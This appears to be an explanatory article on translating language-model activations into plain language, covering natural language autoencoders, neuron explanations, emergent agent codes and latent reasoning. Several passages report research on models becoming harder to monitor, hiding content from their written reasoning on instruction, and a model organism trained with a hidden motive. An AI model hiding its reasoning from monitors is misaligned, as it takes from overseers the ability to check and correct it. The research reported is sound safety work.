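# Using a second model to translate another model's opaque reasoning into plain language

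## What it means to translate a model's internal states

A large language model, the kind of program behind Claude and ChatGPT, turns input text into output text using long lists of numbers that no person can read. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out what those numbers represent. In one method, researchers take a list of numbers from inside the model they are studying, called the target model, and feed it to a second language model, called the translator, which describes in ordinary sentences what the numbers represent. The translator is often a retrained copy of the target. Earlier research posed the same problem for artificial agents that invent their own codes to coordinate with each other.

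A sentence is much easier to use than a list of numbers, but a language model can write a convincing sentence about the numbers even when it has extracted no information from them.

### From text to activations

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. That list is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each position in the text that every layer of the network reads from and adds to. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which stack dozens of such layers. Within a layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier positions, and then a bank of simple units called neurons computes something further from the result. Both steps add their output to the stream. If $h_\ell$ is the vector at some position after layer $\ell$, then

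$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + f_\ell$$

where $f_\ell$ is whatever layer $\ell$ worked out from the stream at this position and the ones before it. After the last layer the model turns the vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, picks a next token on the strength of those scores, appends it to the text and starts again.

An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at one layer and one position. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide, so a prompt of a thousand tokens produces 32,000 activations, or about 131 million numbers. Some of what they hold is a record of the words so far, and some is information that isn't in the text yet. When Claude Opus 4.6 completes a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", its activations at the line break already represent "rabbit" as the rhyme for the second line.

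The numbers in a model's internal states have no dictionary because nobody assigned them meanings. Training adjusts the network's weights until it predicts text well, and it can produce any internal arrangement that helps prediction. Later layers can use the output of earlier layers because training shaped them together. The same training procedure from a different random start would produce a different arrangement.

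Looking at single neurons has also misled people. The most famous case was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neuron for unrelated concepts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputes this. He attributes the mixed neurons in that early image model to architectural problems and weak tools, and reports that ordinary architectural improvements make 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. If he is right about language models too, the case for translators is weaker, but two reasons to use them remain. Most translators read the residual stream, which combines the outputs of many neurons, so clean individual neurons wouldn't make it easy to read. Someone would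 also still have to turn a list of labelled neurons into a description of what the model is doing.

### Why written reasoning no longer suffices

For a while, developers had an easier substitute for translating a model's internal states. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and anyone can read this text, which researchers call a chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, recommended that developers monitor it for intent to misbehave, but warned that the opportunity to do so might be fragile.

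By late 2026, monitoring models by reading their reasoning looked fragile. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before release, presented its evidence in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". One AISI test measures how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Earlier models in the test had reached about six minutes at most. AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their written reasoning.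 Recent models did this better than older ones, but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words.

These tests measure what models can do, not how much reasoning they leave unwritten in ordinary use, and the models that omitted reasoning had been explicitly told to do so. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that requires a long stretch of reasoning.

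The trend will probably continue, though, because much of it seems to come from general progress. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that base models which predict text better also reason better without a chain of thought. Some architectural changes also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can make a model better at controlling what its chain of thought contains. OpenAI calls its measures of these two abilities imperfect proxies, but still expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor by reading their chains of thought.

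In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) gives the same concern as one reason for redirecting his team at Anthropic towards present-day safety work. He reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and cites an OpenAI report that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful to a monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's was. He concludes that methods for inspecting activations directly have become more urgent.

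### Older tools, and what counts as a good translation

Researchers could inspect activations before they used language models to describe them. The simplest method is the probe, a small classifier, usually linear, that is trained to detect one property from an activation $h$. Given enough activations labeled "French" or "English", it learns weights $w$ for which $w \cdot h$ is high on French text and low on English. A probe detects only the property it was trained on, which someone had to choose beforehand, and its output is a number or a single word. *LatentQA*, a paper on training a language model to answer open-ended questions about activations, gives this narrowness as its reason for using answers in sentences.

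Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) without deciding in advance what to look for. An SAE is a network that splits an activation into a few features from a large dictionary it has learned. It might split an activation at the word "Lisbon" into one feature that is active on Portuguese places and another that is active on capital cities. The features don't come with labels, so someone has to study the passages where each one is active and write a label for it. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* uses language models to write the labels, since an SAE can have millions of features, too many for people to label by hand.

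Steering changes a model's activations, whereas probes and SAEs only read them. Researchers add a chosen vector and observe the model's behaviour. If adding a supposed "French" direction makes the model answer English questions in French, the direction is related to French.

A translator offers more than any of these because it can, in principle, mention things nobody thought to look for. The same freedom means it can produce descriptions that sound right but are false. A translation is faithful if it is true of the original state, and plausible if it sounds right to a reader. Suppose a model is asked for a sum and copies the answer from a footnote. A faithful translation of its activations would be "it is copying the footnote", but "it is working through the arithmetic" would also be plausible.

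Confabulation is a confident statement that the original does not support. In one example from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a translator's description attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to the text that the target model was reading, but the text contained no such phrase. Anyone can catch that kind of error by checking the text. Anthropic notes that the same fault could affect statements about the model's internal reasoning, which are harder to verify.

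Even a true translation may be of little use if it repeats what was already visible. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, therefore ask whether translators deliver privileged information, which is available from the target's internal states but not from its input and output. An unwritten suspicion that the conversation is a test would be privileged, but the conversation's topic would not, because the transcript shows it.

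### Three routes to the same answer

A variation on an example from Li and colleagues shows why this is hard to establish. Suppose a target model reads the sentence "Alice flew home to Lisbon for her mother's birthday". Researchers pass its activations to a translator and ask which country Alice comes from. The translator answers "Portugal". It could have got there in three ways:

- It read the state. The target had already linked Alice to Portugal, the activations held that link, and the translator reported it.
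- It recovered the input text and reasoned from that. The activations preserved enough of the wording for the translator to reconstruct the sentence, which is known as text inversion, and the translator drew the conclusion itself. The target may have computed nothing about where Alice comes from.
- It guessed from its own knowledge. The activations gave it little beyond the name, and its own training data happened to include an Alice from Portugal.

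The answer is "Portugal" all three times, so a benchmark that marks it as correct gives each full credit. But suppose the target's training data included a biography in which this Alice is a Brazilian whose family moved to Lisbon, and the target's activations link her to Brazil. A translator that reads the state will answer "Brazil", while one that reconstructs the sentence or relies on its own knowledge will still answer "Portugal". A translator would be most useful in mismatches like this, because the target contains something an outsider wouldn't assume. Li and colleagues built an experiment on such mismatches to tell the sources apart.

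Text inversion has some value as evidence. If the translator can recover the sentence, the target has not discarded it by that layer. But inversion can't reveal anything the target added.

Using a copy of the target as the translator is a natural choice because its layers already work with the same kind of numbers, but it makes the problem worse in one respect. The copy starts with the same knowledge of the world, so its guesses will agree with the target's associations nearly everywhere, and that agreement is no longer informative.

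### Checking without an answer key

A bilingual reader can check a translation from Portuguese against the original, but nobody can read a model's activations that way. Asking the target model about its own state doesn't solve this, because its reply is another output that may not be faithful. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) face this problem in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* when they try to measure whether a model suspects that it is being tested. They can't observe the model's beliefs, so they have no ground truth to compare the measurement with.

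Researchers can make a partial answer key by asking only about things they put into the input themselves, such as the instructions at the top of a conversation. Several methods train their translators on such questions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that this limits training to a narrow range of cases and relies heavily on the translator generalising beyond them. A translator can also score as well on these questions by reconstructing the input text (text inversion) as by reading the state.

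So every method relies on an indirect check, and there are four common kinds. One is to test whether a description predicts the neuron's activity. Given the description "this neuron responds to the names of cities", another model predicts how strongly the neuron will respond to each word of a new passage, and researchers compare the predictions with the real values. A poor match rules out the description, but a good match is less conclusive, because a neuron that responds to any capitalised word after "in" would look like a city neuron on most ordinary text.

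Another way to judge a description is to have a further model try to reconstruct the original activation from the description alone. If the reconstruction is close, the description must have carried much of the activation's information, though not necessarily in the sense a human reader would take from the words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that nothing in this objective forces the text to be readable or to be related in meaning to the activation. Two models trained together could in principle settle on a private code in which, for example, a white jacket stands for a rhyme.

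Researchers can also test a description by steering, which means changing the target's internal state and watching how its behaviour changes. In the couplet about the carrot, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the translator's description, replaced the rabbit and everything that went with it with a mouse, converted both versions back into numbers, and added the difference to the target's activation at the line break. When the added difference was large enough, Claude Opus 4.6 stopped rhyming on "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The steering worked only about half the time, but it connects the description to the model's later behaviour, which a good reconstruction score does not. It supports only the part of the description that the researchers edited. The rest could be invented, including the white jacket, which comes from this same description.

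The remaining check is to train a model to have a hidden flaw and see whether investigators with a translator can find it. Such a model is called a model organism. Anthropic used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a single hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe and asking for tips. Unlike in the earlier checks, the researchers know the correct answer, because they chose the flaw themselves. It is less clear whether success carries over to motives that arise in training without anyone noticing, since a motive installed on purpose may leave plainer traces in the activations. Anthropic calls its exercise a toy model of misalignment.

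## Translating the messages that trained agents invent

Researchers faced a smaller version of this problem in games years before natural language autoencoders. They trained two programs, called agents, on a task that neither could do alone, and let them send each other numbers. Training adjusted both agents to raise a shared score, and the signals that helped raise it became their code.

Ordinary machine translation learns from parallel text, meaning sentences paired with their translations. An invented code has no parallel text and no bilingual speakers. But in games, unlike with language models, researchers control the world the messages are about. They know what the sender saw when it sent a message, so they can check a translation against that.

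### Meaning as belief

*Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) studies a driving game in which two cars that can't see each other have to cross an intersection without colliding. At every step, each agent receives an observation and the other car's last message, then chooses an action and sends a vector of 64 numbers. Agents that do well are presumably exchanging something useful, but it isn't obvious what. They might be reporting exact coordinates, or only announcing when they enter and leave the intersection. The paper also uses two simpler games, in which a sender and a listener see the same two colours or bird photographs, and the listener has to work out from a message which of the two is the sender's target.

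Andreas and colleagues proposed that two messages mean the same thing if they give a listener the same beliefs about the sender's situation. Another approach is to record what people say in the same situations as the agents and pick the phrase that most often goes with a given message, but this fails when people and agents communicate differently. For example, if human drivers often type "not sure", that phrase will appear alongside nearly every message, even though it translates none of them well.

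Let $x_a$ be what the sender observes and $x_b$ what the listener observes. A listener who receives message $z$ can work backwards, giving more weight to situations in which a sender would be likely to send $z$:

$$\beta(z, x_b) = p(x_a \mid z, x_b) \propto p(z \mid x_a)\, p(x_a, x_b)$$

The method therefore needs an estimate of $p(z \mid x_a)$, the chance that a sender in a given situation produces a given message. For the agents, the researchers trained a small network to imitate the sender. For people, they trained a similar network on records of human communication. To collect these records for the driving game, they paid pairs of online workers to play nearly 400 games, which produced more than 2,000 messages.

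The distance between two sets of beliefs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when they are identical and grows as they differ:

$$D_{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \beta') = \sum_{x_a} \beta(x_a) \log \frac{\beta(x_a)}{\beta'(x_a)}$$

The translation of an agent's message $z_r$ is the human phrase $z_h$ with the smallest divergence, averaged over the situations in which both would be used:

$$tr(z_r) = \arg\min_{z_h} \; \mathbb{E}\left[ D_{KL}\big(\beta(z_r, X_b) \,\|\, \beta(z_h, X_b)\big) \right]$$

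There are far too many situations to average over exactly, so the researchers used a random sample.

Suppose the sender's target is crimson, orange or yellow, and one of its messages gives a listener beliefs of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 in those colours. The word "red" gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and "warm" gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. With natural logarithms, the divergences are:

$$\text{red: } 0.7\ln\tfrac{0.7}{0.6} + 0.2\ln\tfrac{0.2}{0.3} + 0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.1} \approx 0.108 - 0.081 + 0 \approx 0.03$$

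$$\text{warm: } 0.7\ln\tfrac{0.7}{0.4} + 0.2\ln\tfrac{0.2}{0.4} + 0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.2} \approx 0.392 - 0.139 - 0.069 \approx 0.18$$

The translation is "red".

### Guarantees and results

The translation that gives a listener the most accurate beliefs isn't always the one that gets the best result. Andreas and colleagues illustrate this with two languages for describing three shapes. One has a separate word for each shape, and the other has only "few" and "many", for the number of sides. The listener has to pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match the target's size. The hexagon is large, but the other many-sided shape is small. Translating "hexagon" as "many" gives the listener the most accurate belief but leaves them unsure which lever to pull. Translating it as "few" is false, but the listener always pulls the right lever. The researchers chose accuracy because they wanted people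 to understand the agents, not only cooperate with them.

They also proved a limit on how much reward this choice can lose. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the listener takes the best action given its beliefs. If the translation's divergence is at most $D$, the average reward falls by at most $\sqrt{2D}$. The proof uses Pinsker's inequality, by which a divergence of $D$ can shift the probability of any event by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$. Changing the beliefs therefore changes the expected reward of any fixed action by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$. The proof applies this bound twice, once in moving from the original beliefs to the translated ones and once in moving back, which gives $2\sqrt{D/2} = \sqrt{2D}$.

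In the colour example, the bound is about 0.23 for "red" and about 0.61 for "warm". These are worst cases. A listener who only had to name the most likely colour would choose crimson after either "red" or the original message, and so would lose nothing from the translation.

A further result applies when people play in different ways, such as when some drivers give absolute positions and others give relative ones. If the groups use separate phrases and exactly one group's phrases match the agents' messages perfectly, the method translates into that group's phrases even if they are rare, which choosing the most frequent phrase does not guarantee.

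The researchers tested the translations by giving a listener a translated message and two possible situations, and having it guess which one the sender had been in. The listener was a simple statistical model of a person, which agreed with real people on 83% of colour judgements and 77% of judgements in the other two games. The table uses Andreas and colleagues' figures to show the listener's accuracy on messages from the agents and, in the last column, on messages that people wrote.

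| Game | Random phrase | Most frequent phrase | Belief matching | Human messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Birds | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Driving | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.77 |

Belief matching worked well for colours and birds. The translated colour messages worked slightly better than the human ones, which the researchers attribute to the agents having found a better strategy than people use. Belief matching worked much less well for the driving game, which motivated the work. An agent that received the original driving messages guessed correctly 85% of the time, so translation lost most of the useful information. In a separate test, the researchers replayed recorded human games with an agent as the other driver and translated the human's messages for it. The average reward was 1.54 with belief matching and 1.49 with the most frequent phrase,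 compared with 1.93 for two agents with a shared code. The pairs completed 67% of games with either translation method.

### When no human phrase fits

The method always returns a phrase, even if none is close. In the colour example, suppose the agents send a message for crimson or yellow but never for orange, so the beliefs it gives are 0.5 for crimson, 0 for orange and 0.5 for yellow. The divergence is about 0.71 for "red" and 0.57 for "warm", so the translation is "warm". A person who reads "warm" will consider orange fairly likely, although the message rules it out. The bound on lost reward is about 1.07, which is more than the full range of possible rewards, so it guarantees nothing. The divergence shows that the translation is poor, but a person who sees only the word can't tell.

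Andreas and colleagues chose their translations from fixed lists, which limits what the translations can reveal about the agents. For the colours, for example, the list contained single words that people had used at least five times. The bird translations included "large bird, black wings, black crown" and "small brown, light brown, dark brown", and the researchers concluded that the agents appeared to rely on coarse attributes such as size and colour. The phrases carry information, since the simulated listener did well with them. But common descriptions of birds are probably mostly about size and colour. If the agents had also been using some visual texture that people never mention, the translations would have looked much the same.

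Longer descriptions would help with some of these gaps. In *Analogs of Linguistic Structure in Deep Representations*, Andreas and Klein (2017) paired message vectors with human expressions that were true of the same things, and found simple operations on the vectors that corresponded to "not", "and" and "or". A translator could in principle use these operations to produce "crimson or yellow", but it still couldn't express a distinction whose parts have no human names.

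### Translation without paired examples

Belief matching needs a record of people communicating about the same situations as the agents. Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) removed this requirement in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*. They used methods for translating between human languages without parallel text, and trained the translator on a set of agent messages and a separate set of English photo captions. Both sets describe the same collection of photographs, but the training data doesn't link any message to the caption of its image.

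The translator starts as a language model trained on English. Further training on the agents' messages gives it a shared internal representation of both languages. Researchers then train it on two tasks. In denoising, it restores sentences in which some words have been shuffled, dropped or blanked out. In back-translation, it translates a sentence into the other language and back, learning to reproduce the original.

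Back-translation rewards a translator for being consistent, which doesn't guarantee that it is accurate. A translator could turn every message about zebras into a sentence about elephants, and every sentence about elephants back into the zebra message, and still recover the original message perfectly. The similarity between the two languages' overall structures should prevent such swaps, because zebras and elephants appear in different contexts, but the degree of similarity varies.

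The agents' messages came from games in which a sender sees a photograph and sends six symbols from an alphabet of 64. The receiver has to pick that photograph out of ten. Levy and colleagues varied how closely the nine wrong options resembled the right one. They scored translations with BLEU, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference text. They compared each translation with five human captions of the photograph and kept the best score.

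| Game | Wrong options when the target is a giraffe | Receiver's accuracy | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any photographs | 80.2% | 6.85 |
| Inter-category | One photograph from each of nine other categories | 78.4% | 9.21 |
| Supercategory | Other animals, such as cows | 77.4% | 6.08 |
| Category | Other giraffes | 70.5% | 7.41 |

These scores are low, but messages from untrained agents scored only 0.071, so the translator wasn't producing matching captions from meaningless input. The same system scored 5.65 on real Chinese captions, though it had far fewer of those to learn from.

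The inter-category code translated best, contrary to Levy and colleagues' expectation that harder games would produce codes that were easier to translate. They suggest that telling categories apart pushes the agents towards the concepts people put in captions. That is plausible, but each BLEU figure averages only three codes, so I would not rely much on the ranking of the other games. A firmer finding is that codes from repeated runs of the same game had little in common. Success in translating messages about a photograph in one code didn't predict success with the same photograph in another, so a translator for one pair of agents is of little use for another pair.

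### Fluent sentences from short messages

The translations read like captions. One from the category game, "Two men are playing a video game together", matches the human caption word for word. The original message was one symbol followed by five copies of another.

The message probably didn't contain all of that. Messages in the category game carried about 6.8 bits of information on average, equivalent to choosing among roughly 110 equally likely messages. The average caption has more than ten words. A message might narrow the scene down to people indoors with a screen, but much of the remaining detail has to come from what the translator learned about typical captions. Levy and colleagues also picked their published examples from the translations with the highest scores. They noticed one case of added detail, where the translation included "and a mouse" for a picture that showed none, and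 they blamed the narrow range of caption lengths in training.

BLEU can't separate the two sources of detail, because the captions describe the photograph and not the message. In the category game, all ten photographs share a category, so a message that meant only "giraffe" wouldn't help the receiver choose between them, yet it chose correctly 70% of the time. Levy and colleagues suspect that the agents used features such as camera angle, background and the size of objects. If so, a translation that names the objects could score well while missing the features the receiver relied on.

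The Chinese test is useful because people can read the original. One caption describes two zebras strolling on the grassland, but the translation was "A herd of elephants walking across a lush green field". Nobody would suspect this mistake from the English alone, which is all people can read when the code is invented. Levy and colleagues proposed translating messages into English and back, then using the original receiver to assess how much detail survived, but left this for future work.

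### Decoding reasoning in vectors

The same questions now apply to latent reasoning models, which are language models that replace some or all of their written working with vectors. At each vector step, the model feeds its last internal vector back in as the next input instead of choosing a word. Most published analyses cover small models trained with one of two methods, Coconut or CODI.

In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) decoded these vectors without a second model. They applied the model's own final scoring step to each reasoning vector and kept the ten highest-scoring tokens. In one problem, the model had to work out how long Carmen spent on 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The top tokens at three successive points in its reasoning were 30, 40 and 70, which are the two subtotals and the answer.

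They then searched for complete correct solutions in this way across a set of arithmetic problems. When the model's answer was right, they found one in 65 to 93% of cases, depending on the model, if they allowed numbers from the question to count. As a control, they searched for solutions to other problems of the same length, and found one in only 2 to 8% of cases. The matches are therefore unlikely to result merely from having ten tokens per vector to choose from.

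Dilgren and Wiegreffe also had a method for cases where nobody knows the solution in advance. It finds a calculation that would give the decoded number, then changes one of the inputs in the question. If the question is edited so that Carmen's crosswords took 12 minutes, the vector that decoded to 30 should now decode to 36. For the smaller Coconut model, this verified a full chain of steps for 67% of correct answers when every edit had to succeed, and 93% when one in three was enough. This is a much better check than comparing with captions, because it tests whether the decoded number changes as the calculation predicts. They still don't claim that the model uses the steps they found. They also note that both training methods rely on written solutions, so models that learn to reason in vectors without them may be harder to read.

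Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, give a good reason for that caution. They trained a control model on the same sequence of lessons as Coconut, but with fixed, learned tokens in place of the vectors that Coconut feeds back to itself. Correct intermediate results were even easier to find in the control than in CODI. The researchers then removed the reasoning positions from each model and measured its accuracy on arithmetic:

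- Coconut fell from 35.7% to 7.7%.
- CODI fell from 41.8% to 25.6%.
- The control fell only from 26.4% to 21.4%.
- A version of Coconut trained on partly shuffled lessons rose from 30.8% to 39.1%.

Whether a number can be read from a vector is therefore a poor guide to how much the model depends on that vector. On logic puzzles, models barely depend on the vectors at all. Coconut scored 98.0% with its vectors and 97.8% without them, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe likewise found that the models almost never needed them. Earlier researchers had interpreted the vectors in such puzzles as a search through several paths at once, but the model could reach its answers without the vectors.

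*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) is more optimistic. It reports that a linear map can reconstruct the written reasoning steps from the vectors, and calls the vectors faithful encodings of those steps. The reconstruction shows that the vectors contain this information, but given Aswal and colleagues' control, it doesn't by itself show that the model uses that information to reason.

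Some newer designs include a second model that translates the vectors into sentences. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning* (2026), a separate decoder can write out the reasoning at any point, and its text never goes back into the part of the system that does the planning. This leaves the reasoning undisturbed, but it also means that mistakes in the text don't affect the answer, so a correct answer isn't evidence that the text is right. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) reports that its own decoder made such mistakes, writing "Ethan" for "Eliza" and "miles" for "meters". The paper calls them inconsequential because the mathematical logic was right. They are more worrying for someone using the text to monitor a model, who couldn't tell from the text alone that a unit was made up.

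### Messages between language models

Language models can also send each other vectors instead of text. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026) surveys eighteen works on the idea. The main attraction is that a model doesn't have to put its internal state into words, which can leave out uncertainty and alternative hypotheses. In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025), the sender passes on its last-layer vectors, and a small trained adapter converts them for the receiver. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) uses a much narrower channel, in which each message is just four vectors of 128 numbers.

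Before translating such messages, it is worth checking that their content matters. Zhang and Emu (2026) did this in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* by replacing each message with one that the same sender had produced for a different problem. If the receiver does just as well with the replacement, any gain from receiving messages can't come from information about the current problem.

Messages from a sender raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, by 15 percentage points on a set of competition mathematics problems. Messages about the wrong problem still raised it by 8.33 points. Only the remaining 6.67 points depended on what the sender had worked out about the right problem, so even a perfect account of that work would leave more than half of the improvement unexplained.

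The content of messages can also matter when the messages seem to have almost no overall effect. On easier arithmetic problems, they lowered the same model's accuracy by only one point, but the swap showed two larger effects that nearly cancelled out. Receiving a message about another problem lowered accuracy by 6.17 points, and having the right content raised it by 5.17. For the larger Qwen3-8B, both effects were reversed, but with only 60 problems the result is too uncertain to establish that the content did any harm.

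## GPT-4 explaining the neurons of GPT-2

A single neuron is the simplest part of a language model to translate, because it produces one number per token and a description only has to account for when that number is high. But even GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model that is tiny by current standards, has 307,200 neurons to describe. In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI published *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, for which GPT-4 wrote an explanation of every neuron in GPT-2 XL and then helped to grade those explanations.

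### Explain, simulate, score

The researchers ran GPT-2 on a large body of text and picked out the passages where a neuron was most active. They showed these to GPT-4, along with the neuron's activity on each token, and asked for a short explanation. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* gives the example "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment".

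GPT-4 then had to simulate the neuron. It received the explanation and some further passages, without the real activity, and predicted how strongly the neuron would respond to each token. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predictions $s_i$ and the real activity $a_i$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})(s_i - \bar{s})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2 \, \sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2}}$$

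Suppose a neuron's activity on the five tokens of "She left Lisbon for Porto" is 0, 0, 8, 1 and 6. GPT-4 has explained the neuron as "places in Portugal", and predicts 0, 1, 9, 0 and 3. The averages are 3 and 2.6, so the score is:

$$r = \frac{(-3)(-2.6) + (-3)(-1.6) + (5)(6.4) + (-2)(-2.6) + (3)(0.4)}{\sqrt{56 \times 57.2}} \approx \frac{51}{56.6} \approx 0.90$$

A score of 1 would mean that the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real activity, and 0 would mean that they have no linear relationship to it. Because the score depends only on the pattern, predictions of 0, 10, 90, 0 and 30 would also score 0.90, although they are far too high.

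OpenAI reported that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly on this measure, though more than 1,000 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, put the number at about 1,700, or roughly 0.6% of all the neurons. OpenAI also found that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting, and that GPT-4 did not explain many of the interesting ones well.

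Scores went up when GPT-4 thought of possible counterexamples and revised its explanation after seeing how the neuron responded to them. More capable explainer models also did better, which gave OpenAI some hope that the method would improve as models improved, though even GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did. The method worked less well on larger target models, possibly because their later layers are harder to explain.

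OpenAI acknowledged several limits. A short explanation can't fit a neuron that does many unrelated things, or one that represents a concept people have no word for. The explanations also cover only what makes a neuron fire, not what its firing does. A neuron that fires on full stops could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or it could be counting sentences, and GPT-4 would have no basis for distinguishing the two. Because the explanations only describe a correlation, even high-scoring ones could fail on unusual text.

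### High scores for wrong explanations

In the Lisbon example, GPT-4 could have written "names of cities" instead, which would lead to the same predictions and the same score of 0.90. The two explanations lead to different predictions only on other text. Suppose the neuron's activity on "Oslo beat Porto in Madrid" is 0, 0, 8, 0 and 0. "Places in Portugal" predicts something like 0, 0, 9, 0 and 0, which scores 1, while "names of cities" predicts 9, 0, 9, 0 and 9, which scores 0.41.

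So the score will catch the mistake if the scoring passages happen to include a foreign city, and they often won't. As Huang and colleagues point out, OpenAI scored each explanation on just ten passages, five containing the neuron's strongest activity and five chosen at random. Their own example is a neuron that fires only on "2000", with the explanation "year 2000 and 2001". Half of what the explanation covers is wrong. But if a fraction $p$ of passages contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random passages does is

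$$1 - (1-p)^5 \approx 5p$$

If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random passages contains it is about 0.5%. The other 99.5% of the time, the random passages don't reveal the error, and the explanation can get a perfect score.

Huang and colleagues then checked how often this happens. They took 300 of the neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8. For each neuron, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that the explanation covers and put them into sentences, and the researchers tested whether the neuron fired on them. They also searched a large corpus for text that made the neuron fire and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the explanation covered it. On average, neurons fired on 64% of the cases their explanations covered, and the explanations covered 50% of the cases where the neurons fired.

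Some of the errors are odd:

| Explanation | Fired as expected | Silent, though covered | Fired, though not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | "Wednesday" | "Thursday" | A sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence |
| Colour-related words | "violet", "pink" | "magenta" | A sentence about someone opening a bakery |
| Technology, especially Linux and robots | "Raspberry Pi" | "Ubuntu" | A sentence about a restraining order |

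Huang and colleagues' test was strict in counting any activity above zero as firing, whereas OpenAI had claimed only that high-scoring explanations account for most of a neuron's strongest activity. A higher threshold would probably have improved the 50% figure, because a neuron's weak activity tends to be the hardest to describe. It couldn't have improved the 64% figure, because a neuron with no activity above zero on "Thursday" wouldn't pass a higher threshold either.

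The researchers also tested whether the explained neurons affect the model's behaviour. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model answers 2024. They ran the model on the same sentence with 2000 in it, copied a neuron's activity from that run into the 2023 run, and checked whether the answer changed to 2001, as it should if the neuron carries the year. They did this for groups of neurons with explanations about numbers, verbs, times and places. On most tasks, neurons chosen using GPT-4's explanations had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Neurons about numbers did somewhat better than random.

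GPT-4's explanations may have been wrong, but single neurons may also matter too little for any label to help. The results support both possibilities. When the researchers chose neurons whose activity closely tracked the relevant words, the effects were much larger, so they had missed better neurons by relying on GPT-4's explanations. But these effects still took hundreds of neurons at a time, and the researchers found no individual neuron whose activity could change the answer in any task.

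Part of the problem is that the explanations are in English, which can be vague. More than 30% of them contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". It isn't clear whether that covers pasta, and nobody can say whether the explanation is true until someone decides. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be a better medium.

### Labelling the features of sparse autoencoders

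If a neuron does several unrelated things, better explainers won't help much, because no short description is correct. This looked like the usual case when Anthropic (2022) wrote that neurons in large language models seemed rarely to correspond to clean features. One response is to keep explaining individual neurons but allow each one several descriptions. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses a group of models to propose explanations, break them into parts, sort the parts into separate meanings and revise each one against the neuron's activity.

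Most researchers switched from describing neurons to describing the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are supposed to have one meaning each. OpenAI's method works on features with almost no changes because a feature, like a neuron, has one number per token. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) used the method to score learned features, which did better than the alternatives tested. The scores fell significantly when the researchers used only random text and left out the passages with the strongest activity. The features kept their lead, especially in early layers, but the drop suggests that explanations fit a feature's strongest activity much better than the rest of its activity.

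When OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4, many features were still hard to interpret, and some activated on text unrelated to their apparent meaning. OpenAI also wrote in *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* that it doesn't "have good ways to check the validity of interpretations".

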